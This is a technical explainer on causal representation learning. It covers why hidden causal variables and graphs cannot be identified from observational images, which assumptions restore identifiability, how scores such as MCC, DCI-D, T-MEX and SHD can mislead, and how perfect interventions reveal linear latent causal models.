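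The theorem covers only independent latent variables, although Locatello and colleagues expected a similar result for dependent ones. A short argument extends the theorem to any SCM whose noise terms can be worked out from its variables. The same recipe scrambles the independent noise terms, and the true structural equations then turn the scrambled terms into new variables. These have the same joint distribution as the true variables and obey the same equations, and an altered decoder turns them into the same photographs. Even someone who knew the correct equations in advance could therefore train a model that fits perfectly but has the wrong variables.

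### What 12,000 trained models showed

An impossibility theorem for arbitrary data does not rule out success on real images, which might have a structure that happens to help autoencoders recover the true factors. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets with known factors of variation. They compared six variants of the VAE, each with six strengths of its extra penalty and 50 random seeds, all with the same network architecture. They then scored each code against the true factors using six measures of disentanglement.

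The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the scores on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%. The rest came from the random seed, so a run with a bad setting often beat one with a good setting.

Identifying the runs that happened to disentangle well required labels. Reconstruction error, the evidence lower bound and other quantities that need no labels had no consistent relation to disentanglement. Locatello and colleagues also tried reusing settings that had scored well in earlier runs. The chosen model matched or beat a randomly selected one in 80.7% of trials when only the seed changed. This fell to 54.9%, only slightly better than chance, when both the dataset and the measure were different.

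If the factors are not identifiable, training can settle on any of many equally good codes, so we would expect results to differ between seeds. Poor optimisation can also make runs differ, so these differences do not prove non-identifiability. Either way, a VAE that reconstructs images well may not have found their underlying factors. The study also found that more disentangled codes did not reliably reduce the number of labelled examples a classifier needed, but few of the models were well disentangled to begin with.

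### Any graph fits a linear model

The graph is even less constrained than the variables. Solving a linear SCM for its variables, as CausalVAE's causal layer does, gives z = (I − Wᵀ)⁻¹ε, where W holds the arrow weights. If the map to the data is also linear, x = Az, then

x = A(I − Wᵀ)⁻¹ε = Âε

where Â = A(I − Wᵀ)⁻¹. The right-hand side is a model with independent latent variables ε, no arrows and a different mixing matrix. Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*, use this argument to show that observational data can never rule out independent latent variables in such a model. The two models agree on every single photograph, since the same noise gives the same x, so the shape of the noise distribution is irrelevant.

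For the three blocks, let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the images that one unit of left, middle and right brightness adds to the average photograph. Then

x = z₁p₁ + z₂p₂ + z₃p₃
= ε₁(p₁ + 2p₂ + p₃) + ε₂(p₂ + 0.5p₃) + ε₃p₃

The first line describes three blocks that influence one another. The second describes three independent dials. One dial brightens all three blocks, another brightens the middle and right blocks, and the third brightens only the right block. The causal influences between blocks in the first line become part of how each dial changes the picture in the second.

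The same algebra can add arrows back in any acyclic pattern. For any other acyclic set of weights Ŵ, we can define ẑ = (I − Ŵᵀ)⁻¹ε and use the mixing matrix Â(I − Ŵᵀ). The product is still Âε. All 25 acyclic graphs on three labelled variables therefore fit the photographs perfectly, whereas only three fit the light-meter readings. Penalizing arrows makes matters worse, because the graph without arrows always fits and has the smallest penalty.

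Allowing nonlinear equations or a nonlinear camera only adds candidates, so more than one still fits the images equally well. Squires and colleagues give a numerical example in which this remains true even after an intervention on one of two latent variables, which is why their guarantees require an intervention on each variable.

### Non-Gaussian noise and pixels with one parent

The absorption argument works only if the mixing matrix can be chosen freely. Some assumptions restrict that choice, and photographs of untouched blocks can then be enough to determine the variables and the graph.

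Non-Gaussian noise helps with part of the problem because it makes rotations of the variables detectable. Two independent uniform variables fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees gives a diamond, where the second coordinate must be zero when the first is at its maximum, so the rotated coordinates are dependent. Independent Gaussians instead form a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation. Locatello and colleagues' recipe avoids the dependence in the diamond by bending the axes, but linear mixing does not allow this. With linear mixing and non-Gaussian noise, ICA therefore recovers the columns of Â up to order and scale.

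For the blocks, these columns are the pictures of the three dials. They do not determine how to divide Â into a camera and a set of causal influences. LiNGAM can recover the arrows between measured variables from non-Gaussian noise because there is no camera, so A is the identity matrix and Â contains only the causal weights.

Pure children can take the camera's place. A pure child is an observed variable with a single latent parent, such as a pixel that only the left block affects. Let two pixels be pure children of the left block, a = λz₁ + noise and b = κz₁ + noise, with independent pixel noise. For any other pixel y, cov(a, y) = λ cov(z₁, y) and cov(b, y) = κ cov(z₁, y). The ratio of these covariances is λ/κ for every y, and an algorithm can look for this constant ratio without knowing z₁. The pattern only appears between two pure children of the same latent variable, which is one reason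 many results require two.

Squires and colleagues summarise how the pure-child requirement has loosened. Silva and colleagues (2006) needed every observed variable to be a pure child, and recovered the graph up to Markov equivalence, which groups together graphs that imply the same independences. Xie and colleagues (2020) needed two pure children per latent variable to recover the full graph, assuming linear equations and non-Gaussian noise. Their condition extends to groups of latent variables with the same observed children. For nonlinear decoders, Moran and Aragam report that pure children can identify the latent variables up to reordering and a nonlinear transformation of each, under further assumptions about the decoder and the correlations between latent variables.

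The three-block scene easily satisfies the requirement. The blocks never move, so if no light spills from one to the next, each has hundreds of pixels that no other block affects. Small changes to the scene can violate the requirement. A glossy table reflects one block's light onto its neighbour, and a camera with automatic exposure darkens the whole picture when any block brightens. If the blocks can move, a given pixel may show any of them, so every block's position and brightness affect every pixel.

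Clusters in the latent variables can also help determine the decoder. Moran and Aragam describe a result for latent variables that follow a mixture of Gaussians and a decoder that is invertible and piecewise affine (made of linear pieces with offsets). Observational data then determine the decoder up to a linear map and a shift. Many neural networks have this form, so the restriction on the decoder is mild. But the absorption argument still applies when a linear map is unknown, so determining the variables and the graph requires further conditions on the clusters.

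### Latent variables with a few discrete values

A weighted sum of variables is easier to distinguish from a single variable when the variables are binary than when they are continuous. For example, the sum z₁ + z₂ of two binary (0 or 1) variables can take three values, so it is not binary.

Kivva and colleagues (2021) weakened the pure-child requirement by assuming that the latent variables are discrete. Their "no twins" condition requires only that no two latent variables have exactly the same observed children. A coloured block with varying hue and brightness violates this condition, because both variables affect the same pixels. The stronger "subset condition" requires that no variable's children all be children of another variable. A ceiling lamp violates it, because the lamp affects every pixel that any block affects.

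*Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (Zhang, Wang and Gu, 2026) proves that observational data can identify both the latent graph, up to Markov equivalence, and the map from latent to observed variables. The main theorem requires the subset condition and two separate sets of observed variables, each containing one child of every latent variable. Each latent variable must also have at least one child outside those sets. Unlike pure children, the variables in the two sets may depend on more than one latent variable. The guarantee holds for all parameter values outside a set of measure zero.

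Part of the proof counts the ways to label the 16 joint states of four binary variables. The data first determine how likely each state is and what its images look like, but not which combination of values it represents. That leaves 16!, or about 21 trillion, possible labelings. The subset condition cuts these to 384, which differ only in the order of the four variables and in which value of each counts as 1. An assumption about the direction of the effects on the observed variables fixes which value counts as 1, leaving 24 orderings that only rename the same variables. Binary values such as "ball present" also keep their meaning, whereas the meaning of "brightness above 3" for a continuous variable depends on the scale of the code.

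Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 synthetic images of balls and a seesaw. Two binary variables record whether two balls sit on a tray. A third records whether the seesaw has lifted another ball, which happens with probability 0.8 if both tray balls are present and 0.2 otherwise. The fourth records whether a ball hidden behind the lifted one has come into view. The method recovered the exact graph, with an arrow from each tray ball to the lifted ball and one from the lifted ball to the visible ball. No other graph is Markov equivalent to this one, so the independences determine the direction of every arrow.

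The images were unusually convenient. Zhang and colleagues removed everything except the balls and reduced each image to 16 by 16 black-or-white pixels. Most of these pixels were empty in every image or depended mainly on one latent variable. They also gave the program the number of latent variables, which was four. The test went beyond the theorem in one respect. The theorem requires every combination of latent values to be possible, but the hidden ball never appears while the seesaw is down.

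The extra structure in their model also helped in simulations. On 10,000 samples from a chain of five latent variables, the method averaged zero errors over 100 runs, while the implementation by Kivva and colleagues averaged about 22. These counts include errors in links to the observed variables as well as in arrows between latent ones. The older method has to find up to 32 clusters in the data. The newer one had an advantage because the data came from the type of model it assumes.

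The assumption that each measurement depends on only a few hidden variables is easier to defend outside photography, because cameras are not designed so that each pixel responds to only a few features of a scene. Zhang and colleagues also analysed a mathematics test whose designers had specified which of seven skills each of its 29 questions required.

Recovering discrete variables does not always require sparse links. A supplementary result by Zhang and colleagues drops the subset condition if the effects of the latent variables add up without interacting, and its remaining conditions allow every latent variable to affect every pixel. For example, if switching on one binary variable adds a to the average image and switching on another adds b, the four average images form a parallelogram whose sides give a and b, even when both variables affect every pixel. For black-or-white pixels, the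 effects must add in the log-odds of a pixel being white. The effects of lamps that switch on and off in a fixed room are nearly additive, but those of an object that can block the view of another are not, because its effect on a pixel depends on what is behind it.

Continuous variables have no such corners that would identify them. When each variable can affect every pixel, as the positions and brightness of moving objects can, the absorption argument applies in full, and the missing information has to come from interventions, paired images, labels or time.

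## How recovery is scored, and how the scores mislead

Identifiability proofs assume unlimited data, so they don't show whether a program has recovered the hidden variables from a finite set of photographs. Checking that requires comparing the program's output with the true values. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2025) note in *CausalVerse* that real image datasets lack these values. Most tests therefore use simulated scenes, where the researchers know the true variables and the arrows between them.

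### Three scores for the variables

The most common score is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). It pairs each true variable with one coordinate of the code, using whichever pairing gives the highest total, and averages the absolute correlations:

MCC = (1/d) max_π Σᵢ |corr(zᵢ, ẑ_π(i))|

Here d is the number of true variables and π runs over the possible pairings. Take the three-block chain and the misleading code (z₁, u, z₃), with u = z₂ − 2z₁. The first and third coordinates are exactly right, so their correlations are 1. The covariance of z₂ and u is 1 and their variances are 5 and 1, so their correlation is 1/√5, or 0.45. No other pairing scores higher, so MCC = (1 + 0.45 + 1)/3 = 0.82.

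The second score, R², measures how well the whole code predicts each true variable. A regression model, called a probe, makes the predictions, and

R²ⱼ = Var(prediction of zⱼ) / Var(zⱼ)

The reported figure is usually the average over variables. The misleading code has an R² of 1, because z₂ = u + 2z₁.

DCI-D, the disentanglement part of a larger set of scores, also starts from a probe. Let Qᵢⱼ be the importance of coordinate i for predicting variable j. Then

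pᵢⱼ = Qᵢⱼ / Σₖ Qᵢₖ
Dᵢ = 1 − H(pᵢ) / log d
DCI-D = Σᵢ wᵢDᵢ

where H is the entropy and wᵢ is coordinate i's share of all the importance. Dᵢ is 1 if the coordinate helps to predict only one variable, and 0 if it helps equally with all of them. Suppose the importance is the size of the regression coefficient. In the misleading code, u and z₃ each help with one variable, but the first coordinate has importance 1 for z₁ and 2 for z₂, which gives D₁ = 0.42. It carries three fifths of the total importance, so DCI-D = 0.6 × 0.42 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.65.

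So the same code gets 0.82, 1 and 0.65. The scores differ because they test for different equivalence classes, which Joshi and colleagues set out:

| Score | What a perfect code may still change |
|---|---|
| MCC with ordinary (Pearson) correlation | The order and linear scale of the variables |
| MCC with rank (Spearman) correlation | The order, and a monotone transformation of each variable |
| R² with a linear probe | Any invertible linear mixing, plus a shift |
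| DCI-D | The order and scale; with a flexible probe, also a nonlinear transformation of each variable |

A score that doesn't match the theorem can understate or overstate recovery. If a code stores the cube of every variable and the variables are Gaussian, the Pearson version of MCC is 0.77 and the Spearman version is 1. The Pearson score understates recovery if the theorem allows nonlinear changes of each coordinate. Conversely, an R² of 1 is no evidence that a method has separated the variables.

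### Why causal data inflate MCC

Here are four codes for the three-block chain. The third column shows what MCC would be if the blocks had the same variances but did not influence one another.

| Code | MCC | MCC with independent blocks | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| (z₁, z₂, z₃) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (z₁, z₂ − 2z₁, z₃) | 0.82 | 0.92 | 1 |
| (z₁ + z₂, z₂, z₃) | 0.98 | 0.80 | 1 |
| (z₂, z₂, z₂) | 0.88 | 0.33 | 0.79 |

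The last code repeats the middle block's brightness three times. It contains no separate information about the other two blocks, yet its MCC is higher than that of the second code, from which one can compute every brightness value exactly. The middle block's brightness correlates at 0.89 with the left block's and 0.75 with the right block's, and MCC counts those correlations as if the code had recovered the blocks.

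This is normal in causal data, because an arrow makes its cause and effect correlate, except in special cases such as two paths that cancel. The correlation grows as the influence gets stronger relative to the noise, so MCC tends to be least informative where the causal links are strongest. Disentanglement benchmarks usually avoid the problem by drawing their factors independently. Correlation can also lower the score, as in the second row, where the code subtracts the part that the two blocks share.

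Joshi and colleagues derive the effect for three variables with variance 1, of which the second and third have correlation ρ and the first is uncorrelated with both. The code stores the first one correctly and mixes the others into z₂ + kz₃ and kz₂ + z₃, with k between 0 and 1. Then

MCC = ⅓ (1 + 2(1 + kρ) / √(1 + k² + 2kρ))

With k = 0.9, the score is 0.83 at ρ = 0 and 0.98 at ρ = 0.9, although the mixing is the same. The score is lowest at ρ = −k and approaches 1 as ρ approaches 1 or −1. Because it equals 1 only in the limit, the claim in *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) that a mixture of this kind gets an MCC of 1 is too strong.

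### Testing the scores with codes made to order

A trained network can fail for many reasons, so its score is hard to interpret. Joshi and colleagues avoided this problem by not training anything. They sampled the true variables and computed codes from them with formulas. Because they knew how each code related to the true variables, they could check whether each score was correct. By default, they used 1,000 samples and five variables, and averaged over five random seeds.

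In the first experiment, every pair of variables had the same correlation, and the code was either a rescaled copy of the variables or a linear mixture of all of them. MCC reached 0.97 for the mixture. DCI-D separated the two kinds of code better, but it fell to nearly zero even for moderate mixing, so a mixed code that kept all the information was hard to tell from a useless one. R² was stable, so the paper recommends it for correlated variables, although it cannot detect mixing.

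A second experiment removed variables from the code. With ten independent variables, MCC stayed at 1.0 even when the code kept only one, because the score averages over matched pairs. R² dropped to about 0.1, as it should. The paper proves that DCI-D tends to 1 however many variables the code has lost, because a lost variable has no importance for any coordinate and so drops out of the weighted average. Its headline result is a perfect DCI-D after the loss of nine variables out of ten, but elsewhere it describes DCI-D as declining steadily in this experiment. One possible reason is that some probes, which the proof does not cover, scale the importances to sum to one for every variable, including variables they cannot predict.

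Omitting a variable from the code is sometimes harmless. If one variable is the cube of another, the code needs only one of them, and R² and DCI-D correctly stay near 1 when the other is left out. Omitting a variable that depends jointly on two others, as voltage does on current and resistance, is just as harmless, but all the scores penalised it.

Codes with more coordinates than variables caused further errors. If a code stores an angle as its sine and cosine, the pair determines the angle, but neither coordinate correlates perfectly with it. MCC was therefore about 0.85 with two coordinates per variable and fell to about 0.65 with ten. DCI-D instead became misleadingly high for linear mixtures, rising from 0.42 to 0.80 as the number of coordinates grew from 1.5 to 10 times the number of variables.

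The last experiment used random numbers as the code. With n samples, the correlation between a true variable and an unrelated coordinate is not exactly zero but varies around it with a standard deviation of about 1/√n. MCC then picks the best match from m coordinates, and the largest of m such values is about

√(2 log m / n)

This is roughly the MCC that a worthless code gets by chance. The real figure can be much higher in small samples. With half as many coordinates as samples, Joshi and colleagues observed 0.83 where the formula gives 0.48. They advise distrusting MCC whenever m/n exceeds 0.1. The ratio is only a rough guide, since at m/n = 0.1 the formula gives 0.21 for 10 coordinates and 100 samples but 0.10 for 100 coordinates and 1,000 samples.

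For three blocks and 1,000 photographs, the formula gives 0.05, so chance matters much less than correlation between the variables in typical CRL simulations. Chance matters more when people search a large pretrained model for meaningful features. With 4,096 coordinates and 300 labelled examples, the formula gives 0.24.

These faults affect much of the published evidence. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 62 papers on CRL and nonlinear ICA from 2020 to 2025 and found that 25 relied on MCC, nine on R² and two on DCI.

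### T-MEX: testing with the other variables held fixed

Yao and colleagues designed a score for causally related variables. Their test-based measurement exclusivity score, T-MEX, starts from a table V of zeros and ones that records which true variables each coordinate should contain. For a method that promises to separate the variables, each coordinate has a single one. For a method that promises only groups, a coordinate can have several. The calculation then has three steps:

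1. For every coordinate ẑⱼ and true variable zᵢ, test whether the two are independent given all the other true variables.
2. Write 1 if the test finds dependence and 0 if it does not.
3. Count the entries that differ from V.

Zero is the best score. Conditioning on the other variables removes the correlation that inflates MCC. Among photographs with the same left and right brightness, the left block's brightness no longer varies with the middle block's, so a coordinate that contains only z₁ passes the test. If the tests made no errors, the four codes in the table above would score 0, 1, 1 and 4, so the triple copy would rank last.

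Real tests make errors. If each test has a false alarm rate of α and detects true dependence with probability at least β, the expected score of a correct code is at most α × (zeros in V) + (1 − β) × (ones in V). For three blocks, with α = 0.05 and β = 1, this bound is 0.3.

In a simulation, Yao and colleagues compared three codes meant to contain only z₁, one of three related hidden variables. The first came from a fully trained model and the second from a model trained for only 51 steps. The third was the first code plus 0.2z₂ − 0.1z₃. The codes' average T-MEX scores over 50 datasets were 0.12, 1.18 and 2.00. Although the first code contained neither z₂ nor z₃, it had an R² of 0.75 for z₂ and 0.80 for z₃, because z₁ helps to predict both. T-MEX tracked the error in a causal effect estimated by adjusting for the learned z₁, while R² did not.

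They also applied the score to real videos of ants, from a randomised experiment on whether exposure to a pathogen changes grooming. Of 2,400 classifiers of grooming behaviour, they kept those that were more than 80% accurate. Among these, classifiers whose output depended on the treatment even after conditioning on the true behaviour produced larger errors in the estimated effect (p = 0.0047). The classifiers were trained on human labels, so this result supports using the score to check measurements more than to test unsupervised recovery.

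T-MEX counts unwanted dependencies without measuring their size. The contaminated code had an R² of 0.94 for z₁ and the barely trained one 0.67, yet the contaminated code got the worse T-MEX score. With enough data, a test will detect even a trace of another variable, but it may miss a large one when data are scarce or the variables are so correlated that little variation remains after conditioning. No valid test of conditional independence can detect every kind of dependence between continuous variables, so the choice of test affects the score. Tests also fail when variables are related by an exact law. For example, voltage cannot vary once current and resistance are known, so the test finds no dependence on voltage even in a coordinate that captures it perfectly. Joshi and colleagues found T-MEX robust to correlation for correctly separated codes, but rate it as failing when the code drops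 variables or has extra coordinates.

### Scoring the graph

The structural Hamming distance (SHD) is the number of arrows to add, remove or reverse to turn the learned graph into the true one. Conventions differ on reversals. *Causal Discovery with Continuous Additive Noise Models* counts each mismatched pair of variables once, whereas *Signature Kernel Conditional Independence Tests in Causal Discovery for Stochastic Processes* adds up the differences between the two tables of arrows, so that a reversed arrow counts twice. For the true chain left → middle → right, the two conventions give:

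| Learned graph | SHD, reversal counts once | SHD, reversal counts twice |
|---|---|---|
| No arrows | 2 | 2 |
| Left → right ← middle | 2 | 2 |
| Right → middle → left | 2 | 4 |
| Left ← middle → right | 1 | 2 |
| Average of all 25 acyclic graphs | 2 | 2.64 |

The second row has the same arrows as the graph that causal discovery returns for the misleading code. Under the first convention, it scores no better than an empty graph or a random guess.

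When the true graph is larger and sparser, an empty graph is a harder baseline to beat than a random one. With ten variables and ten true arrows, the empty graph has a structural Hamming distance (SHD) of 10, while random graphs with ten arrows average 16.7. A method could therefore do much better than random guessing and still score worse than the empty graph.

SHD also gives equal weight to errors with unequal consequences. Adding left → right to the true chain raises SHD by 1, but with enough data the extra arrow gets a weight near zero and every predicted effect is still correct. Reversing left → middle also raises SHD by 1 under the first convention, but it makes three of the six predicted effects wrong (left on middle, left on right, and middle on left). The structural intervention distance, which *Causal Discovery with Continuous Additive Noise Models* (2013) reports alongside SHD,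 counts these wrongly predicted effects instead.

Petersen (2024), in *Are You Doing Better Than Random Guessing?*, shows that random guesses can score well on other common measures. The true graph had five variables and eight arrows, and the guesses were 1,000 random graphs with seven arrows each. Ignoring direction, the median guess had a precision of 0.86 (the share of its links that were real) and a recall of 0.75 (the share of real links it found). Petersen therefore recommends reporting random guesses as a negative control. *Nonasymptotic causal structure learning in generalized linear DAGs with continuous optimization* (2026) does this for SHD. For each simulated dataset, it draws a random graph with as many arrows as the learned one, and it reports how often the random graph does at least as well.

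When the variables are hidden, a graph score is also meaningful only if the learned variables are right, and an SHD of 0 does not prove that they are. Yao and colleagues replaced the first of three variables with a mixture of the first two and ran LiNGAM on the result, which returned the correct graph in 77 of 100 random models. The noise in the second and third variables was tiny, so the mixture was almost a rescaled copy of the first variable. Other systems might give a lower figure.

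### Scoring a distribution over graphs

Some methods return a probability for each possible graph, called a posterior, instead of a single graph. The usual score is then the expected SHD, the average over graphs G drawn from the posterior q:

E-SHD = E[SHD(G, G_true)], with G drawn from q

Another score is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The posterior gives a probability for each possible arrow. *Causal Discovery from Temporal Data* (2023) defines the curve by accepting all arrows whose probability is above a threshold and plotting the share of true arrows accepted against the share of absent arrows accepted, as the threshold moves from 0 to 1. The area is the probability that a randomly chosen true arrow ranks above a randomly chosen absent one, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives 0.5, and so does an empty graph, because all possible arrows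 are tied. For the area under the precision–recall curve, the baseline is instead the share of possible arrows that are real, which is 2 out of 6 for the blocks.

Even a correct posterior can get mediocre scores. Three graphs fit the light-meter readings of the Gaussian chain equally well, so if their prior probabilities are equal, the correct posterior assigns one third to each. Their SHDs are 0, 1 and 2, counting each reversal once, so the posterior's expected SHD is 1. Its AUROC is 0.75. A method that assigned probability 1 to the wrong graph left ← middle → right would also have an expected SHD of 1.

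In *Challenges and Considerations in the Evaluation of Bayesian Causal Discovery*, Karimi Mamaghan, Tigas and colleagues (2024) found the same problem in experiments with five measured variables, few enough to compute the exact posterior. With five samples, the exact posterior scored worse than some approximations to it. The rankings became more trustworthy with 100 samples, especially when the data could determine the graph.

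One remedy is to compare equivalence classes. *Since Faithfulness Fails* (2025) converts both graphs to a form that leaves an edge undirected if observational data cannot determine its direction, so all three graphs for the blocks score 0. This is fair to a method that had only observational data, but it would hide errors that a method with interventional data could have corrected.

### Scoring the edge weights

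For linear models, the usual score for parameters is the mean squared error of the weights:

MSE = (1/d²) Σᵢⱼ (Ŵᵢⱼ − Wᵢⱼ)²

The true weights for the blocks are 2 and 0.5, so a program that sets every weight to zero has an error of (4 + 0.25)/9 = 0.47. A program that recovers everything correctly but stores the middle block's brightness multiplied by ten has weights of 20 and 0.05. Its error is 36, even though the rescaling doesn't change the photographs it predicts.

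Yao and colleagues give the general rule that multiplying the cause by α₁ and the effect by α₂ multiplies the weight by α₂/α₁. The error is therefore meaningful only if something fixes the scale, such as labels or an assumption about the noise variance. Dividing each variable by its standard deviation also fixes the scale, and changes the true weights to 0.89 and 0.75, but the signs can still differ. The scale doesn't matter for a hidden variable that serves only as a common cause to adjust for, since any invertible function of it allows the same adjustment.

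### Checklist for a reported score

1. Find out which ambiguity the method's theorem allows, and check that the score tests for that one.
2. Before trusting an MCC, look up the correlations between the true variables. Copies of a single variable make a useful baseline.
3. Check that the code kept every variable. MCC does not show this, and DCI-D may not.
4. Compare the number of coordinates with the number of samples, and look for the score of a random code.
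5. Read an SHD next to the number of true arrows, which is the empty graph's score, and next to the score of random graphs with as many arrows as the learned one.
6. Read graph and weight scores only together with a score for the variables.
7. If the data cannot determine the graph, work out what a perfect method would have scored.
8. For edge weights, ask what fixed the scale and the sign.

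## How interventions reveal a linear hidden causal model

Photographs of untouched blocks fit any acyclic graph, but interventions narrow the choice because the same decoder must then fit several datasets with different hidden equations. Squires and colleagues worked out how many interventions are enough when the causal equations and the mixing are both linear.

### What an intervention does to the data

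In the linear model x = Az, the columns of the mixing matrix A are the pictures that the blocks add to the photograph. In simulations, A is often a random projection, a matrix of random numbers.

As long as A loses no information, some matrix H undoes it, so that z = Hx. Each row hᵢ of H is a readout for one latent variable: weighting the measurements by the entries of hᵢ and adding them up gives zᵢ. The noise terms have readouts too. Solving equation i for its noise and dividing by the noise's standard deviation σᵢ gives the readout

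bᵢ = (hᵢ − Σⱼ Wⱼᵢ hⱼ) / σᵢ

For the middle block, whose equation is z₂ = 2z₁ + ε₂, this is b₂ = h₂ − 2h₁.

The method needs only the covariances of the measurements, in the form of the precision matrix Θ. This is the inverse of the covariance matrix, or its pseudoinverse if there are more measurements than latent variables. Because the scaled noise terms are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the precision matrix has one term per equation:

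Θ = Σᵢ bᵢbᵢᵀ

Here bᵢbᵢᵀ is the table of products of every pair of entries of bᵢ. An intervention on variable t replaces b_t with a new vector b_t′ and leaves the other terms alone. Subtracting the precision matrix of the untouched system, Θ₀, therefore cancels everything except the equation that changed:

Θ_t − Θ₀ = b_t′b_t′ᵀ − b_t b_tᵀ

The rank of this difference is the number of independent directions in it. If t has no causes, b_t and b_t′ are both multiples of h_t, so the rank is 1. If t has causes, the two vectors generally point in different directions and the rank is 2.

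Covariances don't isolate the change in this way. Halving the standard deviation of the left block's noise changes all nine entries in the covariance matrix of the three brightness values, but only one entry in their precision matrix.

### From matrix differences to the graph

Suppose an experimenter has four batches of photographs. One shows the untouched blocks, and each of the others follows a perfect intervention on a different block, but nobody wrote down which. (The left block has no incoming arrow to remove, so the intervention on it has to change its noise variance.) The differences contain these directions:

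| Target | Directions in Θ_t − Θ₀ | Rank | Rank without h₁ | Rank without h₁ and h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | h₁ | 1 | – | – |
| Middle | h₁, h₂ | 2 | 1 | – |
| Right | h₂, h₃ | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The algorithm of Squires and colleagues starts with the variables that have no causes and works downstream:

1. Find a difference of rank 1. Its direction is the readout of a variable without causes, up to scale. Here that is the left block.
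2. Remove this direction from the other differences, and look for one whose rank has dropped to 1. All the direct causes of its target are already in the order, so the target comes next. This picks the middle block and, after another round, the right one.
3. Find the ancestors of each new variable by putting the earlier directions back one at a time. If the rank rises to 2, the variable with that direction is an ancestor, and so are its own ancestors. The result is the transitive closure, which for the blocks has a third arrow from left to right.
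4. Use the order to split every precision matrix into its separate vectors bᵢ. A Cholesky factorisation, which writes a matrix as a product of triangular factors, does this. The split is unique because each bᵢ involves only variable i and variables before it.
5. Take one readout from each intervention. Because the interventions are perfect, b_t′ is just h_t divided by the new noise level. Together these rows make up H, and its pseudoinverse is A.
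6. Write the untouched vectors bᵢ in terms of the readouts. For the blocks, b₂ = h₂ − 2h₁ gives a weight of 2, and b₃ = h₃ − 0.5h₂ gives a weight of 0.5. Since b₃ contains no h₁, the extra arrow from left to right has weight zero and disappears.

We can also identify the untouched batch without a label. For each batch, we add up the ranks of its differences from all the others. The untouched batch has the smallest total.

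### A pair of variables with one intervention missing

Squires and colleagues give a small example of what goes wrong when an intervention is missing. It has two latent variables and two measurements:

z₂ = ε₂
z₁ = −z₂ + ε₁
x₁ = −2z₁ + 2z₂
x₂ = 2z₁ − z₂

Both noise terms have variance 1 before any intervention. The first intervention reduces the variance of ε₂ to 1/4. The second, added only in the last row of the table, replaces the equation for z₁ with z₁ = ε₁.

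| Environment | Covariance matrix | Precision matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | [[20, −16], [−16, 13]] | [[3.25, 4], [4, 5]] |
| Intervention on z₂ | [[8, −7], [−7, 6.25]] | [[6.25, 7], [7, 8]] |
| Intervention on z₁ | [[8, −6], [−6, 5]] | [[1.25, 1.5], [1.5, 2]] |

Writing the measurements in terms of the noise gives x₁ = −2ε₁ + 4ε₂ and x₂ = 2ε₁ − 3ε₂. Someone with only the first two datasets could therefore take ε₁ and ε₂ to be the latent variables, with no arrow between them and a different mixing matrix. This independent pair produces the same measurements as the linked pair, before and after the intervention on z₂.

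The two datasets determine one of the two hidden variables. The difference between their precision matrices is [[3, 3], [3, 3]], which has rank 1 and direction (1, 1), so z₂ is x₁ + x₂, up to scale, in both models. The datasets don't determine the other variable, which is 0.5x₁ + x₂ in the linked model and 1.5x₁ + 2x₂ in the independent one.

The intervention on z₁ resolves the ambiguity. It changes the precision matrix by [[−2, −2.5], [−2.5, −3]], which has rank 2, so z₁ has a cause. The new precision matrix is the sum of the outer products of (1, 1) and (0.5, 1) with themselves, so the readout of z₁ is 0.5x₁ + x₂. The original matrix is the same kind of sum, with vectors (1, 1) and (1.5, 2). Since 1.5x₁ + 2x₂ equals z₁ + z₂, this sum must be the noise in z₁, and the arrow from z₂ to z₁ has a weight of −1.

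### One perfect intervention per latent variable

The theorem assumes a linear SCM with uncorrelated noise, a linear mixing that loses no information and is the same in every environment, and one target per intervention. If the data cover the system without intervention and one perfect intervention on each latent variable, the precision matrices determine the graph, the targets, the mixing matrix and the weights. Only the names and scale of the latent variables remain undetermined, and Squires and colleagues fix the scale by setting the largest entry of each readout to 1. If the interventions are soft, the precision matrices determine the transitive closure of the graph, but in general not the graph itself.

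In the worst case, d interventions are also necessary. Suppose we intervene on the left and right blocks but not the middle one. The misleading code (z₁, u, z₃), where u = z₂ − 2z₁, then fits every dataset, because u remains pure noise under both interventions. The data therefore cannot rule out the false graph left → right ← u. Intervening on the middle block would rule it out, because setting z₂ = ε₂ gives u = ε₂ − 2z₁, which depends on the left block.

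Fewer interventions can reveal part of the model. In the two-variable example, an intervention on z₁ alone gives a difference of rank 2, which is enough to determine the graph and the target. Squires and colleagues report preliminary computations suggesting that the weights and the mixing matrix would remain undetermined. If the variables were measured directly, d − 1 interventions on single variables would be enough to find the graph, so hiding the variables adds only one intervention in the worst case.

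### What soft interventions leave open

To see why soft interventions are not enough, replace the middle block's brightness by ẑ₂ = z₂ + z₁. The equations become

ẑ₂ = 3z₁ + ε₂
z₃ = 0.5ẑ₂ − 0.5z₁ + ε₃

Suppose a model replaces the middle block's true variable z₂ with a false one, ẑ₂ = z₁ + z₂, where z₁ is the left block's variable. This adds an arrow from the left block to the right block, and an altered decoder produces the same photographs. A soft intervention that changes the true equation to z₂ = 0.5z₁ + ε₂ changes the false one to ẑ₂ = 1.5z₁ + ε₂, which also looks like a soft intervention. A perfect intervention distinguishes the two, because it makes z₂ independent of z₁, while ẑ₂ = z₁ + ε₂ still depends on it.

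Interventions that change only the noise variance are even less informative. The independent pair in the earlier example would fit the data even if the experimenter changed the noise variance of both variables. Squires and colleagues exclude this case by requiring that a soft intervention do more than rescale b_t.

Non-Gaussian noise helps recover the latent variables, but it does not remove the need for perfect interventions. *Linear causal disentanglement via higher-order cumulants* (Leyes Carreno, Meroni and Seigal, 2024) uses cumulants, which extend the variance to features such as skewness. With these, it can recover more latent variables than measured ones, for example three from two. In the worst case, the method still needs one perfect intervention per latent variable. Soft interventions can rule out some graphs that have the right transitive closure, but the paper proves that no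 number of soft interventions determines all the parameters.

Environments that differ in more ways can determine the graph without perfect interventions. *Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement* (Chen, Liu and Wang, 2025) lets all the weights and noise distributions change between environments. It assumes that at most one noise term is Gaussian, that the number of latent variables d is known, and that there are at least d environments. The weights on the arrows into each variable must also vary independently enough across environments. The false model with ẑ₂ fails this last condition because its two arrows into the right block always have weights of equal size and opposite sign.

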